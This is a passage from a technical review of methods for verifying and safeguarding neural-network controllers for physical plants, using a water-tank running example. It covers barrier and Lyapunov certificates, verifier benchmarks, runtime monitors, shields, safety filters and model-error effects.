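With the original inlet, the level after one second is h(next) = h + 0.02u(h) − d, where the demand d is at least 0. The claim is that a level starting at or below 2.6 m never rises above 2.6 m. The proof has two cases.

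- **Below 2.4 m.** The valve is fully open, so h(next) = h + 0.02 − d. This is less than 2.42 m.
- **From 2.4 m to 2.6 m.** The opening is 5(2.6 − h), so h(next) = h + 0.1(2.6 − h) − d, which is at most 0.9h + 0.26. That expression is largest when h is 2.6, where it equals exactly 2.6.

Either way, the level is still at or below 2.6 m after one second. The same argument then applies to each following second.

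The proof would also hold for any inlet that raises the level by up to 0.2 m a second, ten times the real rate. It assumes that the sensor is accurate and the valve moves instantly. It doesn't show that the tank refills in time, but the network meets the 120-second limit for refilling to 1.0 m because it keeps the valve fully open below 2.4 m.

### Barrier functions

The tank proof is an example of a general method. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state of the plant and meets three conditions:

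1. B is at most 0 in every permitted starting state.
2. B is greater than 0 in every unsafe state.
3. If B is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 after the next step, whatever the disturbance.

If the first and third conditions hold, B always stays at or below 0, so by the second condition the plant never reaches an unsafe state. For the tank, B(h) = h − 2.6 works because the permitted starting levels are at or below 2.6 m, the unsafe levels are above 2.8 m, and the two-case calculation establishes the third condition. Researchers call a set of states forward invariant if the plant never leaves it once inside, as with all levels up to 2.6 m.

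### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function shows that a plant stays out of unsafe states, but not that it settles at a resting point. Control engineers show that with a Lyapunov function V, which works like height in a bowl. V is 0 at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the plant can take. If V never rose but could stay constant, the plant could stay away from the resting point indefinitely.

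Suppose customers draw water at a steady rate, enough to lower the level by 0.005 m a second if the valve were shut. The level then settles at 2.55 m, where the valve is a quarter open. The distance from that level, V(h) = |h − 2.55|, is a Lyapunov function. It shrinks by 10% a second when the level is between 2.4 m and 2.6 m, by 0.015 m a second when the level is below 2.4 m, and by 0.005 m a second when it is above 2.6 m.

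This is true from any starting level, including 3.0 m, at which the site is already flooded, so stability doesn't imply safety. The proof also assumes constant demand, because a change in demand moves the resting point. The barrier function doesn't need that assumption, which makes it more useful as a certificate for a tank with varying demand.

In many plants, only some starting states lead back to the resting point. These states form the region of attraction, and many researchers try to prove that it is large. For example, in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train the controller while estimating this region.

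### Searching for a certificate

No general method finds a Lyapunov function for every nonlinear plant, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as one. Training uses sample states, so the network might violate the Lyapunov conditions somewhere between them. A learner and a verifier therefore take turns. The learner proposes a function, and the verifier searches the whole range of states for a violation. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds that state to the training data and tries again. If the verifier proves that none exists, the function is a certificate.

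For the tank, a learner might first propose that the level never exceeds 2.4 m. The verifier returns a counterexample in which the level rises from 2.4 m to 2.42 m when there is no demand. The learner then proposes 2.5 m, and the verifier finds a rise from 2.5 m to 2.51 m. The third proposal, 2.6 m, has no counterexample. If the loop runs out of time before it finds a certificate, engineers cannot tell whether the controller is unsafe or the learner was searching for too simple a function.

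*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) makes verification easier by dividing a ReLU network into its flat pieces, within each of which every neuron stays either active or inactive. The tank's Lyapunov function V has two pieces, one on each side of 2.55 m. Hyperlyve lists all the pieces and checks them in parallel. The lowest value on a flat piece is always at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. The slope is also constant on each piece, so the plant's own equation is the only curved part of the test of whether V falls.

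One example is a two-variable system that is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. The first candidate function, a network with eight neurons, divides the plane into 16 pieces. Hyperlyve found violations in ten of them and returned a counterexample for each. The program lists pieces more than 150 times as fast as competing tools.

There is also less to verify when a network's structure guarantees some of the required conditions. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses networks that are positive away from the resting point whatever their weights, so the verifier has to test only the remaining conditions. The paper demonstrates the method on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system, both typical in size for this research.

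### Reachable sets and over-approximation

Engineers can also calculate where the plant could go instead of looking for a certificate. The reachable set contains every state the plant could be in after a given number of steps, from any permitted start and with any permitted disturbance. For example, if a tank's level starts between 2.0 and 2.1 m, it will be between 2.01 and 2.12 m after one second and between 2.02 and 2.14 m after two. If these sets avoid the unsafe levels for 60 one-second steps, the tank is safe for a minute. The result extends to all later times only if the plant has entered a set it can't leave, such as levels up to 2.6 m.

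For larger networks, the exact set of states the plant can reach is too complicated to compute, so tools use over-approximation, which means computing a simpler set that is certain to contain it. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the plant is safe, but if it does contain some, the plant may still be safe because it may never reach them.

The simplest tools track only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. For a tank level between 2.4 m and 2.6 m, such a tool computes a valve opening between 0 and 1, then adds the highest inflow to the highest level and gets 2.62 m. This is too high because the valve is closed at 2.6 m, but the tool does not track how the opening depends on the level. Splitting the range into narrower slices reduces the error but never eliminates it. A slice 0.1 m wide just below 2.6 m gives 2.61 m, and one 0.01 m wide gives 2.601 m.

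A better tool keeps the linear relation between u and h, here u = 5(2.6 − h), and gets 0.9h + 0.26 directly. The most successful verifiers combine such relations with splitting. Even the crude tool can prove the limit the company cares about. When the level starts below 2.6 m, the tool never predicts more than 2.8 m, and above 2.6 m the valve is closed and the level can't rise. Properties with some slack are much easier to prove than exact ones.

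The excess matters more in a closed loop, because each step starts from the enlarged set of the one before. Fink and colleagues note that most such tools therefore cover only a limited number of steps.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft and advises the pilot or autopilot either that there is no conflict or to make a weak or strong turn left or right. One design stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it in the memory of certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. The networks were an early prototype, separate from the fielded system.

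Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear and a standard solver can handle it quickly, but 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that avoids trying most of them. The solver lets a neuron temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs it, and considers the active and inactive cases separately only if the neuron has been repaired five times. Considering both cases for about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

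The researchers used Reluplex to test ten properties. For example, it proved that none of 42 networks ever reports "clear of conflict" in two sets of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It took about 110 hours in total to prove a property about distant, slower aircraft on 41 networks, and it ran out of time on four more. For another property, it took 11 hours to find a counterexample, where a network contradicted the table. The researchers planned to correct that network by retraining it.

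One property failed on 35 networks, and the researchers decided that the property was wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away. But the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" may be rated differently for an aircraft already in a turn.

All of these properties are static. A network that never reports "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is ahead could still recommend a turn too late. Proving that following the advice avoids collisions requires a model of how both aircraft fly, and Katz and colleagues left that proof to future work.

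### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Progress since 2017 is easy to measure because an annual competition still uses the same networks and properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case, proving 139 and refuting 47. Reluplex had taken 110 hours to check one property on 41 networks; PyRAT, a French tool, took less than three seconds on each of the 45 networks. PyRAT ran on a graphics processor, so better algorithms account for only part of the gain.

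| Test in the 2026 competition | Subject of the proof | Network parameters | Inputs or state variables | Cases solved by the best tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Network alone | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | Closed loop | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Small-image classifiers | Network alone | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 152 of 180 |

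Fink and colleagues estimate that the leading tools can verify networks of up to tens of thousands of ReLU neurons, but only for proofs about the network alone. The networks in the closed-loop test are far smaller. Each combines the controller, the plant's equations and a barrier-type certificate in a single network, so an ordinary verifier can check the whole loop. The proof has to cover the entire permitted range of states, whereas a proof about an image classifier usually covers only slight changes to one picture.

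Another closed-loop test concerns the stability of a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. Two tools solved all 80 cases, and the others proved none. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, because the equations contain sines and cosines that many tools can't handle. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and any difference between it and the equations needs a separate argument.

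The competition includes networks that predict how to supply a given demand on a power grid. Tools try to prove that, for all demands near a known one, the prediction exceeds limits on voltage, line flow and generation by no more than a set tolerance. The best tool solved 68 of 69 cases. These proofs are also static, so they do not cover how the grid behaves while operators move it to the new settings.

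Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 94 results from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN, as incorrect or missing a required counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developer had AI write the code. For most cases nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. A company that relies on one verifier is in the same position as the researchers whose audit tool "proved" a false property of the steel-rolling programs. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

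### Growth with dimension

A plant's dimension is the number of variables needed to describe its state. The tank has one, its level. Dividing each variable's range into 100 slices gives 100 cells for the tank, a trillion for a plant with six variables, and 10,000 trillion for one with eight. Good tools skip most of these cells, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input that violates a simple property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Yarbrough and colleagues proved the matching result for checking a ReLU Lyapunov function.

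*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes tests on a ring of linked subsystems with up to eight state variables and calls verification in higher dimensions an open challenge. Under LQR, a standard linear control method used for comparison, the share of the state range proved invariant fell from 60% with two variables to 0.55% with eight. Geometry probably explains much of the drop, because a round region can fill 79% of a square but only 1.6% of an eight-dimensional cube.

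Older methods are also limited to small systems. Sum-of-squares programming looks for a polynomial certificate that can be written as a sum of squares and so can't be negative. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, puts the method's practical limit at about ten state variables. A distillation column or a regional grid can have hundreds.

### Proving the parts separately

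Engineers can get around the limit by dividing the plant into parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that each part meets its guarantee as long as its neighbours behave as assumed. Suppose the tank supplies a second tank downstream. Engineers prove that the first never releases more than ten litres a second, and that the second never overflows if it receives at most ten. Each proof involves only one tank's level, so a chain of 20 tanks needs 20 small proofs instead of one proof in 20 dimensions.

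The argument can become circular if the parts affect each other. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Xiu and colleagues, 2023) gives each subsystem its own controller and a type of Lyapunov function that bounds how strongly its neighbours can disturb it. If each of two subsystems passes on at most half of a disturbance, the disturbance returns at no more than a quarter of its strength and dies away, but if each doubles it, it returns four times as strong and the separate proofs don't establish that the whole system is stable. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) addresses the general theory of combining Lyapunov functions in this way.

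Local proofs take little computation for some plants, such as monotone ones, in which a higher value now never leads to a lower one later. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) shows how to verify such plants by evaluating each subsystem only at the boundaries of a set of cells, without an explicit model of it, and then checking one condition on the whole system. The tank with its two-neuron controller is monotone. Calculating that a level of 2.6 m with no demand leads to 2.6 m therefore also proves that no lower level or higher demand can lead to more than 2.6 m.

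Both the plant and the network can be divided to make verification easier. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes a tool that splits the verification of a large network into a series of smaller problems so that verifiers don't run short of memory.

When engineers divide a system to verify it, each part must tolerate anything its neighbours are allowed to do, including combinations of behaviour that never occur. A safe plant can therefore fail the test, and its engineers then have to find tighter guarantees or accept a more cautious controller.

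### Neural controllers at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has tried some of these methods on its own equipment. In one project, engineers verified selected properties of a neural network that imitates model predictive control for a Large Hadron Collider cooling tower. One property was whether the network can ever choose a fan speed within a given range. To check this, they gave the verifier the opposite claim, that every input leads to a speed outside the range. A counterexample would then be an input that produces a speed within the range.

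The cooling-tower properties that Fink and colleagues describe are static, meaning they concern the network's commands. Proving that the water stays within its temperature limits would also require a model of the tower. CERN is also exploring neural networks for radiation monitors, for aligning the crystals that help clean up the particle beam, and for steering beams. The radiation-monitor project has taken first steps in formal verification, and a study is under way of how the crystal-alignment network responds to small input errors.

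The review concludes that no single method covers every use. General-purpose model checkers can express almost any property and can examine the code that will actually run, but Fink and colleagues found them unsuitable for large networks. Lyapunov and barrier functions fit tasks such as temperature regulation, but building valid ones for large nonlinear networks is still a research problem. Agreeing on requirements is also difficult, because safety engineers, control engineers and formal methods specialists each describe them in their own terms and often misunderstand one another.

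### From temporal logic to a network

Most of this work trains a network and then tries to prove properties of it. *Automated Synthesis of Verified Neural Network Controllers from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (O’Quinn and Taylor, 2025) starts from the specification instead. Its pipeline, intended for critical infrastructure, turns safety and progress requirements written in temporal logic into a deep neural network that satisfies all of them by construction.

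Linear temporal logic has no physical units, so someone still has to define "the level is too high" in metres and describe how the valve affects the level. If conventional software could design a controller from the same specification, as Dionysos does for vehicles, there must be another reason to use a neural network, such as lower memory use.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers round their results, and this rounding affects both the verifier and the controller.

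Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used ordinary rounded arithmetic. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the calculation if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that this check increases confidence in the answers but does not guarantee that they are correct.

Rounding can even make it unclear whether a property holds. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet its conditions exactly. If the output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample avoids a penalty, but the result no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. The organisers specified one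 version of the software used to run the networks, because other versions can round differently.

The tank's controller has the same problem at 2.6 m, where the proof has no margin. Suppose the valve moves only in steps of 1% and rounds up. At 2.5999 m the network outputs an opening of 0.0005, the valve opens by 0.01, and the level rises to 2.6001 m. The theorem about 2.6 m is then false for the installed system. Including the rounding in the calculation gives a new limit of 2.6002 m, because the extra opening adds at most 0.0002 m and the valve closes above 2.6 m. The new limit is still far below 2.8 m, but if the company had relied on the original proof and set its alarm at exactly 2.6 m, the alarm could go off during normal operation.

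## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Engineers can use a learned controller that they can't prove safe if they put simpler, provably safe software between it and the plant. A runtime monitor checks the plant on every cycle, and a trusted backup controller takes over before the plant reaches a state that the backup couldn't handle. The proof covers only the monitor, the backup and the plant, so it holds whatever the learned controller does.

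### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the best-known way to combine a monitor with a backup controller. The monitor decides whether the main controller or the backup controls the plant. The main controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The backup is simpler and doesn't have to do everything the main controller does (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). At a water tank, for example, it could just close the valve. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

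The monitor's rule for switching to the backup controller must be based on the backup's recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the backup is certain to keep the plant safe. The main controller can stay in control as long as the plant will still be inside this region by the time the backup could take effect. The last safe moment to switch therefore depends on how fast the plant's state can change, how long the backup takes to act and how large the sensor errors can be, but not on how the main controller works.

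### The tank's trip point

The earlier calculations assumed a valve that moves instantly. Suppose instead that the valve keeps passing full flow for 5 seconds after a close command, that the monitor takes up to 1 second to detect a high level, and that the sensor may be wrong by 0.02 m. In the worst case nobody draws water, so the level rises by 0.02 m every second. It rises 0.10 m while the valve closes and 0.02 m before the monitor reacts, and the sensor may already read 0.02 m too low:

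trip point = 2.8 − 0.10 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 2.66 m.

The monitor must close the valve when the reading reaches 2.66 m. The real level may then be 2.68 m, and it can rise to 2.70 m before the monitor reacts and to 2.80 m before the flow stops. The language model's program, which closes the valve at a reading of 2.78 m, was safe with a valve that closed instantly, but with these delays it could let the level reach 2.92 m.

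The same trip point works for a PID controller, a neural network or a program that an intruder has altered, but it is right only for this plant. If the company fits the stronger pump that adds 0.03 m a second, the trip point falls to 2.60 m, and a monitor still set to 2.66 m would let the level reach 2.86 m.

### Shields

A shield checks each command and replaces those it forbids. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the plant. If the controller chooses from a short list of commands, the shield can remove the unsafe ones.

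Suppose the tank's valve can be closed, half open or fully open. Simplex takes control from the main controller at 2.66 m, whereas a shield leaves it in control but limits its choices. Water enters half as fast through a half-open valve, so the same calculation gives a trip point of 2.72 m for a valve already half open. The shield can therefore allow the half-open setting between 2.66 m and 2.72 m while forbidding full opening.

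This extra freedom requires a more detailed model, because the shield has to predict what each command could lead to in each state. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a model and a safety property, calculates the risk of every command in every state, and blocks commands whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. In a simulated grid world with slippery floors and lava, an agent with a risk limit of 1% or 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. An agent without a shield learned the task reasonably well but kept having accidents throughout training.

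When no model exists, the method in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns one from sampled behaviour and accounts for uncertainty in the learned model. But the samples come from a simulator, so errors in the simulator can carry over to the shield.

### Control barrier filters

A control barrier filter makes the smallest change to a command that keeps the plant safe. The barrier proofs for neural controllers checked a finished network before installation, whereas the filter enforces a similar condition while the plant runs. Write m for the margin that remains, which at the tank is 2.8 − h. The barrier condition limits how much of the margin the plant can use up in one step:

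m(next) ≥ (1 − a) × m, with a between 0 and 1.

If the margin starts at or above zero, it can never become negative. With a = 0.1, the level may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin each second. For a valve that moves instantly and a tank with no demand, this means 0.02u ≤ 0.1(2.8 − h), or

u ≤ 5(2.8 − h).

Below 2.6 m the limit is above 1, so the filter changes nothing. At 2.7 m the limit is 0.5, so if the main controller requests an opening of 0.3, the filter allows it, but it reduces a request of 0.8 to 0.5. When there are several valves or motors, the filter chooses the permitted combination of commands with the smallest squared difference from the requested combination.

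According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the guarantee requires a safe starting state, a valid barrier, accurate equations for the plant, a command that can satisfy the barrier condition, and consistent timing. The slow valve disrupts this timing. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) handles such delays by applying the barrier condition to a predicted state. If every command to the tank's valve takes 5 seconds to have an effect, the filter should use the level expected in 5 seconds. When the valve has been fully open for a while, the level will rise another 0.10 m before a new command takes effect, so the filter has to start reducing the opening at 2.5 m instead of 2.6 m.

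Sometimes no safe command exists. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is coasting towards an obstacle and may be unable to brake hard enough. The paper's filter therefore allows a violation of the condition but keeps it as small as possible. The tank also has no safe command at 2.75 m if the valve has been fully open and nobody is drawing water, because the level will reach 2.85 m whatever the filter does.

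A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead, as model predictive control (MPC) does. It searches for a series of commands that stays within the limits and ends in a set of states known to be safe, while keeping the first command as close as possible to the requested one. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes training such a filter without the plant's equations. But the paper's test for certifying the trained filter uses those equations, so a company that wants the certificate still needs a model.

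### Violations and lost performance

In simulation, filters can prevent safety violations with little loss of performance. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in which a controller balances a pole on a cart. An ordinary reinforcement learning controller was outside the safety limits in 23% of steps, while one with a barrier filter never was. Their average rewards were almost identical, at 88.5 and 88.6. The comparison used only three training runs of each controller.

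*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields on controllers trained only on recorded data. The worst 1% of results with a shield were better on average than the typical result without one. With plenty of data, controllers performed equally well with or without a shield.

A safety filter that makes the smallest possible correction now may have to make larger ones later, which can increase the total correction. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that learns to take later corrections into account. In a simulated collision-avoidance task with 100 new starting positions, it cut total correction by about half.

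*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce long-run performance. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes a command only if the command would take the plant out of the largest set of states from which some controller can keep it safe forever. The best controller behind this filter performs as well as the best controller that never breaks the safety limit.

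Oh and colleagues also tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car. The first allowed a proposed command only if a simulation showed that the backup controller could then bring the car to a safe stop. With this filter, the car had no violations, even during training, and performed as well as or better than cars without a filter. The second used a neural network to judge whether a state was safe. The network made mistakes, so the filter reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. Calculating a perfect filter exactly becomes impractical beyond about six state variables, so larger plants need approximate ones.

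### Dependence on the filter

The theorem is the best argument that a good monitor makes the main controller's quality irrelevant to safety. Performance still depends on the main controller, which has to learn to work with the filter. *FAITH* (2026) reports that a controller trained without accounting for the filter's corrections performed worse once the filter was in place.

A controller trained with a filter may also be dangerous without one. Gadipudi and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning controller for groups of robots with a barrier filter in place. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of runs. The filter had corrected every unsafe command during training, so the controller never experienced their consequences. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues had already warned of this dependence in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and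 Performance* (2022).

Engineers can avoid it by training the controller to imitate the filter as well. Gadipudi and colleagues did this in simulated near-collisions. The controllers that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 runs without a filter. Versions that received data on the whole scene collided in up to 8% of runs.

Results measured behind a filter can therefore hide a poor controller. Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, measured this effect in simulated buildings with two safety layers on the heating controls. A simple rule-based controller had an average violation score of 0.736 before correction and 0.302 afterwards. One neural controller used about 590 kWh with both layers on, but 2.6 million kWh when Wang switched off the second layer, which restricts the equipment to combinations of settings found in past records. However, for all six learned controllers,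 temperature violations were larger after correction than before, perhaps because the second layer doesn't check the temperature.

The main controller's quality also affects how much the monitor has to intervene. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) measured how strongly a filter would have to correct simulated automated vehicles. The result was 1.3% for a controller trained with the barrier condition and 10.0% for one trained with a distance-based method.

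As with any layer of protection, the more often the monitor and backup are needed, the more accidents there will be. If the tank's monitor and backup together fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed, a main controller that needs them once a year will let the tank overflow about once in 1,000 years, and one that needs them every day will let it overflow about once in three years. The main controller's quality would be irrelevant only if the monitor and backup never failed, and they can fail in several common ways.

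### Shared sensors

A monitor can't detect a danger that its sensors miss. Nesti and colleagues put a Simplex system on a small rover. A neural network steered the rover along a corridor, and a monitor slowed or stopped it near obstacles. Both used distances from the same laser scanner. The scanner was a sensible choice for the monitor because it measures distance more reliably than a camera does. But if it missed an obstacle, the network could drive the rover towards the obstacle and the monitor would not intervene.

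*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different sensors or algorithms reduces the risk of such common faults. Physical laws can also be used to check a system. *BALLAST* (2026) protects industrial plants against cyberattacks. It compares sensor readings with a simulation of the plant and with a mass balance, which tracks how much material enters and leaves. The mass balance can expose an error even when the sensors and the simulation agree.

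If the tank's level sensor sticks while the valve is open and there is no demand, a monitor with separate flow meters on the inlet and outlet could calculate after two seconds that the level must have risen by 0.04 m, and close the valve.

### Late detection

An inaccurate plant model can make a monitor act too late. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex system on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering commands to imitate a fault. The monitor predicted where the robot would be one control step (0.05 seconds) later, and switched to the backup controller immediately if the backup couldn't recover from that predicted position.

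In 4,000 simulated runs using the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. The researchers then drove the real robot around circles of three sizes and made the monitor look further ahead. The table shows their total results for two backups, used separately and together.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
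|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof's equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Looking further ahead made up for these omissions, but the researchers found the right distance by experiment, so the proof doesn't cover it. Even 70 interventions without a violation can't rule out a 4% failure rate.

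Switching earlier also takes control away from a main controller that might have recovered by itself. In three runs on an urban route, with a neural network driving and a monitor look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the monitor intervened only three times in total, excluding the start and finish. Each intervention lasted about a second or less.

False alarms give engineers a reason to make a monitor less cautious. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's side safety zones small because larger ones would have stopped it repeatedly in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this acceptable because the neural network could not request more than 1 m/s. The safety of the side zones therefore depended on a property of the main controller, even though the monitor was supposed to remove the need to rely on that controller.

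### Repeated switching

The main controller may drive the plant straight back to the trip point after regaining control. Suppose the main controller at the tank always requests full opening, demand is at its maximum, and the monitor returns control when the reading falls below 2.66 m. The valve then closes and reopens about every 12 seconds. The tank doesn't overflow, but the valve wears out. If the monitor waits until the level falls to 2.46 m, the cycle takes about 50 seconds.

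Nesti and colleagues used different thresholds for switching to the backup controller and switching back in a system where a motor keeps a pendulum balanced upright. They calculated an instability index that is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the region from which they estimated the backup could recover the pendulum. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and returned control only when it had fallen to 0.1.

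A gap doesn't prevent every bad interaction between a controller and its safety filter. Jäger and colleagues note that barrier filters can also switch on and off rapidly near the safety limit. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) add in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filter can make a stable system circle endlessly or settle in the wrong place. For example, a robot might stay stopped in front of an obstacle, safe but unable to finish its job, because its controller keeps steering towards the goal behind the obstacle and the filter keeps cancelling the command.

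### Plants with no safe stop

Stopping is a simple backup. Nesti and colleagues' rover stopped when someone threw a cardboard box in front of it. The stop command followed within 100 milliseconds, and a person had to give approval before the neural network could drive again. The simulated car in Oh and colleagues' tests could also stop safely, so the first filter could guarantee zero violations.

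The pendulum has no such option, because it falls if the motor stops. Its backup has to keep balancing it, and can do so only from a limited range of angles and speeds. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in aircraft is similar, because the backup has to fly a recovery manoeuvre. In such systems, an error in the estimated recoverable region can cause the failure that the backup is meant to prevent. Nesti and colleagues checked their estimate by simulating many states on the region's edge with the pendulum's properties changed by 5%. The backup recovered from all of them, but they acknowledge that such sampling offers no absolute guarantee.

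For a tank that supplies a hospital, the backup could use the old on-off rule with a set point of 2.0 m instead of just closing the valve. It would then need a working sensor and valve for as long as it is running.

### A backup that has rarely run

A backup controller may sit idle for years and then have to take over in an emergency. Jäger and colleagues' results show why testing each part separately isn't enough. With the monitor looking half a second ahead, neither of their two backups had a violation when used alone, across 86 interventions in total. When the monitor could also switch between backups during a recovery, there were three violations in 43 interventions. The researchers traced them to switches to the faster backup, although such switches were safe in the mathematical model.

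Equipment can also deteriorate while nobody uses it. If the tank's valve becomes stiff and passes full flow for 8 seconds instead of 5, the level can reach 2.86 m even though the monitor acts correctly at 2.66 m. The water company could detect this by having the monitor close the valve once a month, when the tank level is low, and timing how long the flow continues. To test the whole sequence, engineers can deliberately introduce faults, as Jäger and colleagues did by reversing the steering, while leaving enough margin for the plant to exceed its limit safely.

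## Model errors and the amount of testing a safety claim needs

Proofs and monitors both depend on a description of the plant. That description may be incomplete, or the plant may change after engineers write it. The two-neuron tank controller shows how a valid proof can mislead when the description is wrong.

### The proved controller with a slow valve

The proof established that this controller never lets the level rise above 2.6 m if the valve moves instantly. Suppose every command takes effect 5 seconds late. Nobody is drawing water, the valve has been fully open for a while, and the level is rising steadily through 2.40 m.

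| Seconds after passing 2.40 m | Level | Opening the controller requests | Opening in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.400 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.500 m | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.580 m | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 2.604 m | 0 | 0.23 |
| 18 | 2.615 m | 0 | 0 |

The controller starts closing the valve on time, but the water keeps flowing at the rate commanded 5 seconds earlier, so the level peaks at about 2.615 m. The theorem's 2.6 m bound is therefore false for this tank, although the proof contains no mistake.

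The level still stays well below the company's limit of 2.8 m. The proved level was 0.2 m below the limit, and the slow valve used only 0.015 m of that margin. But the original proof doesn't show how much delay would push the level past the limit, because its equations contain no delay. With a delay of 14 seconds the same rise would peak at 2.79 m, and with 15 seconds it would reach 2.81 m.

Model errors that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. The original proof covers an inlet up to ten times as strong as the real one, and the tank also stays safe with the 5-second delay alone. But with both the delay and an inlet three times as strong as the real one, the level reaches 2.83 m, so an engineer who tested each error separately would miss the problem.

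To prove that the margin is large enough, engineers have to include the delay in the model. The controller requests a closed valve at the first reading of 2.6 m or higher. The level is then below 2.62 m, because one second of filling adds at most 0.02 m. Commands already on their way can keep the valve open for another 5 seconds, which adds at most 0.10 m. A tank that starts at or below 2.6 m therefore never exceeds 2.72 m, however much customers draw. This bound is looser than the old one, but it holds for the tank with the slow valve.

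### The Darmstadt heating network

The learned controller at the Technical University of Darmstadt's research factory had a similar problem on real equipment. Lademann and colleagues compared it with the factory's rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and 3 real days.

| Measure | Simulation, rule-based | Simulation, learned | Real plant, rule-based | Real plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
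| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below the target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Mean runtime of the heat and power units (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward (closer to zero is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

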